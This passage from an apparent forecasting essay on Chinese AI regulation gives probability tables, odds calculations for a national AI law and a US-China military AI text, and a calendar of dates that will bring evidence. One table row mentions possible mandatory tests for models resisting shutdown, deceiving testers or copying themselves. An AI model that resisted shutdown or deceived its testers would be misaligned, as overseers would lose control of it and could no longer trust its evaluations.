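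| Will Chinese rules require developers to test for loss of control before a public release? | 31 December 2027 | A regulation, or a standard that companies must meet to get a filing number, requires tests for resisting shutdown, deceiving testers or self-copying | Guidance and voluntary benchmarks | 20% |
| Will a published safety rule cover AI used by the police, state security or the army? | 31 December 2028 | The text names one of them, or all state bodies without excepting them, and requires testing, limits or suspension | Export rules, content rules, secrecy rules | 12% |

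American and Chinese presidents have met in person six times since November 2023, when AI became a regular subject, and only the 2024 meeting in Lima produced a published text on AI and weapons. That gives the military question a base rate of one in six, or about 17%. Bessent's account is a reason to estimate a higher probability. But China left the agreement out of its own readout in November, and tariff cuts and the trade truce will probably take up much of the next meeting, according to AsiaOne. Udinmwen found no explanation from either side of how the agreement would work, which suggests that a detailed text is not close.

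The CAC could add the loss-of-control tests to a filing procedure China already has, and Concordia AI reported in September that the regulator had flagged the danger. But Concordia AI also reported that CAICT, a state think tank, gave loss of control a fairly low priority despite rating its severity very high. Guidance on labelling AI content took about two years to become binding, even though labels also help censors.

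The figure for police and military users follows from the indicator table and the starting probability of 30%:

0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.125

More than a quarter of the 12.5% chance of a yes comes from futures in which the rule exists but the agencies stay exempt in practice. A yes would therefore raise the forecast from 30% to 72%, which still leaves considerable doubt. A forecaster would need to see an agency change what it does to settle the question.

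The question about the AI law is the best one to work through in full, because its history supplies a base rate.

1. Count the past. Barring a surprise in the last weeks of December, four calendar years will have passed since the State Council first planned a draft, with no draft in any of them. A raw base rate of zero would be silly, so a forecaster can use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure: (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 17%. The odds are 0.20.
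2. Check another comparison. The legislature put both the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law on its five-year plan in September 2018 and published drafts of both in 2020. The AI law is already slower than that. Either something is blocking it or it is overdue, and the comparison doesn't show which, so the odds stay where they are.
3. Add the firmer official language of 2026, when the State Council and then an NDRC official promised faster work on the law. Officials would probably talk like this in 75% of cases where a draft was a year away, and in 30% of cases where it wasn't, since they have been wrong before. The ratio is 2.5. The two statements come from the same push, so they count once. The odds rise to 0.50.
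4. Add the opposition. State media carried articles against a comprehensive law in April, and a weak economy makes ministries wary of burdening companies. A ratio of 0.8 seems about right. The odds fall to 0.40, which is a probability of 29%.

The forecast depends mostly on the third step, which sets the ratio for official language. A ratio of 1.5 gives a forecast of 19%, and a ratio of 4 gives 39%.

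A published draft of an AI law would by itself be weak evidence of limits on the state, because a state that treats AI as a security matter may also want such a law. But it would give forecasters some months to study the scope clause before the law passed. The two data laws of 2021 each passed within a year of their first published drafts.

### Dates that will bring evidence

- **Mid-December 2026.** Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Besides a military text, the most useful result would be a definition of an AI incident. As of 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
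- **January 2027.** The trade truce expires. Promises on AI made while the two sides are bargaining over tariffs and chips deserve a lower ratio than usual, because Beijing would have another reason to make them.
- **No fixed date.** The commerce and science ministries will publish the final export list. The draft has 14 new bans and 26 new restrictions across AI, biomedicine and solar power, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). An exemption for foreign safety testing would be a small good sign.
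- **Spring 2027.** The National People's Congress meets in March, and the legislature and the State Council usually publish their yearly legislative plans in the following months. A plan that schedules a first reading of an AI law would justify raising the 29% considerably. Another promise of "research" would justify lowering it.
- **September 2027.** TC260 has released a version of its safety framework every September since 2024. The thing to check is whether companies have to run any of its tests.
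- **Autumn 2027.** The Communist Party holds its next congress and chooses a new leadership. The people who made the promises of 2026 may no longer be the ones who have to keep them.
- **March 2028.** A new National People's Congress begins its term. China carried out large reorganisations of Party and state bodies at the same point in 2018 and 2023, so a testing body with a veto, or a transfer of AI oversight to the police, is more likely to appear then than in 2027.
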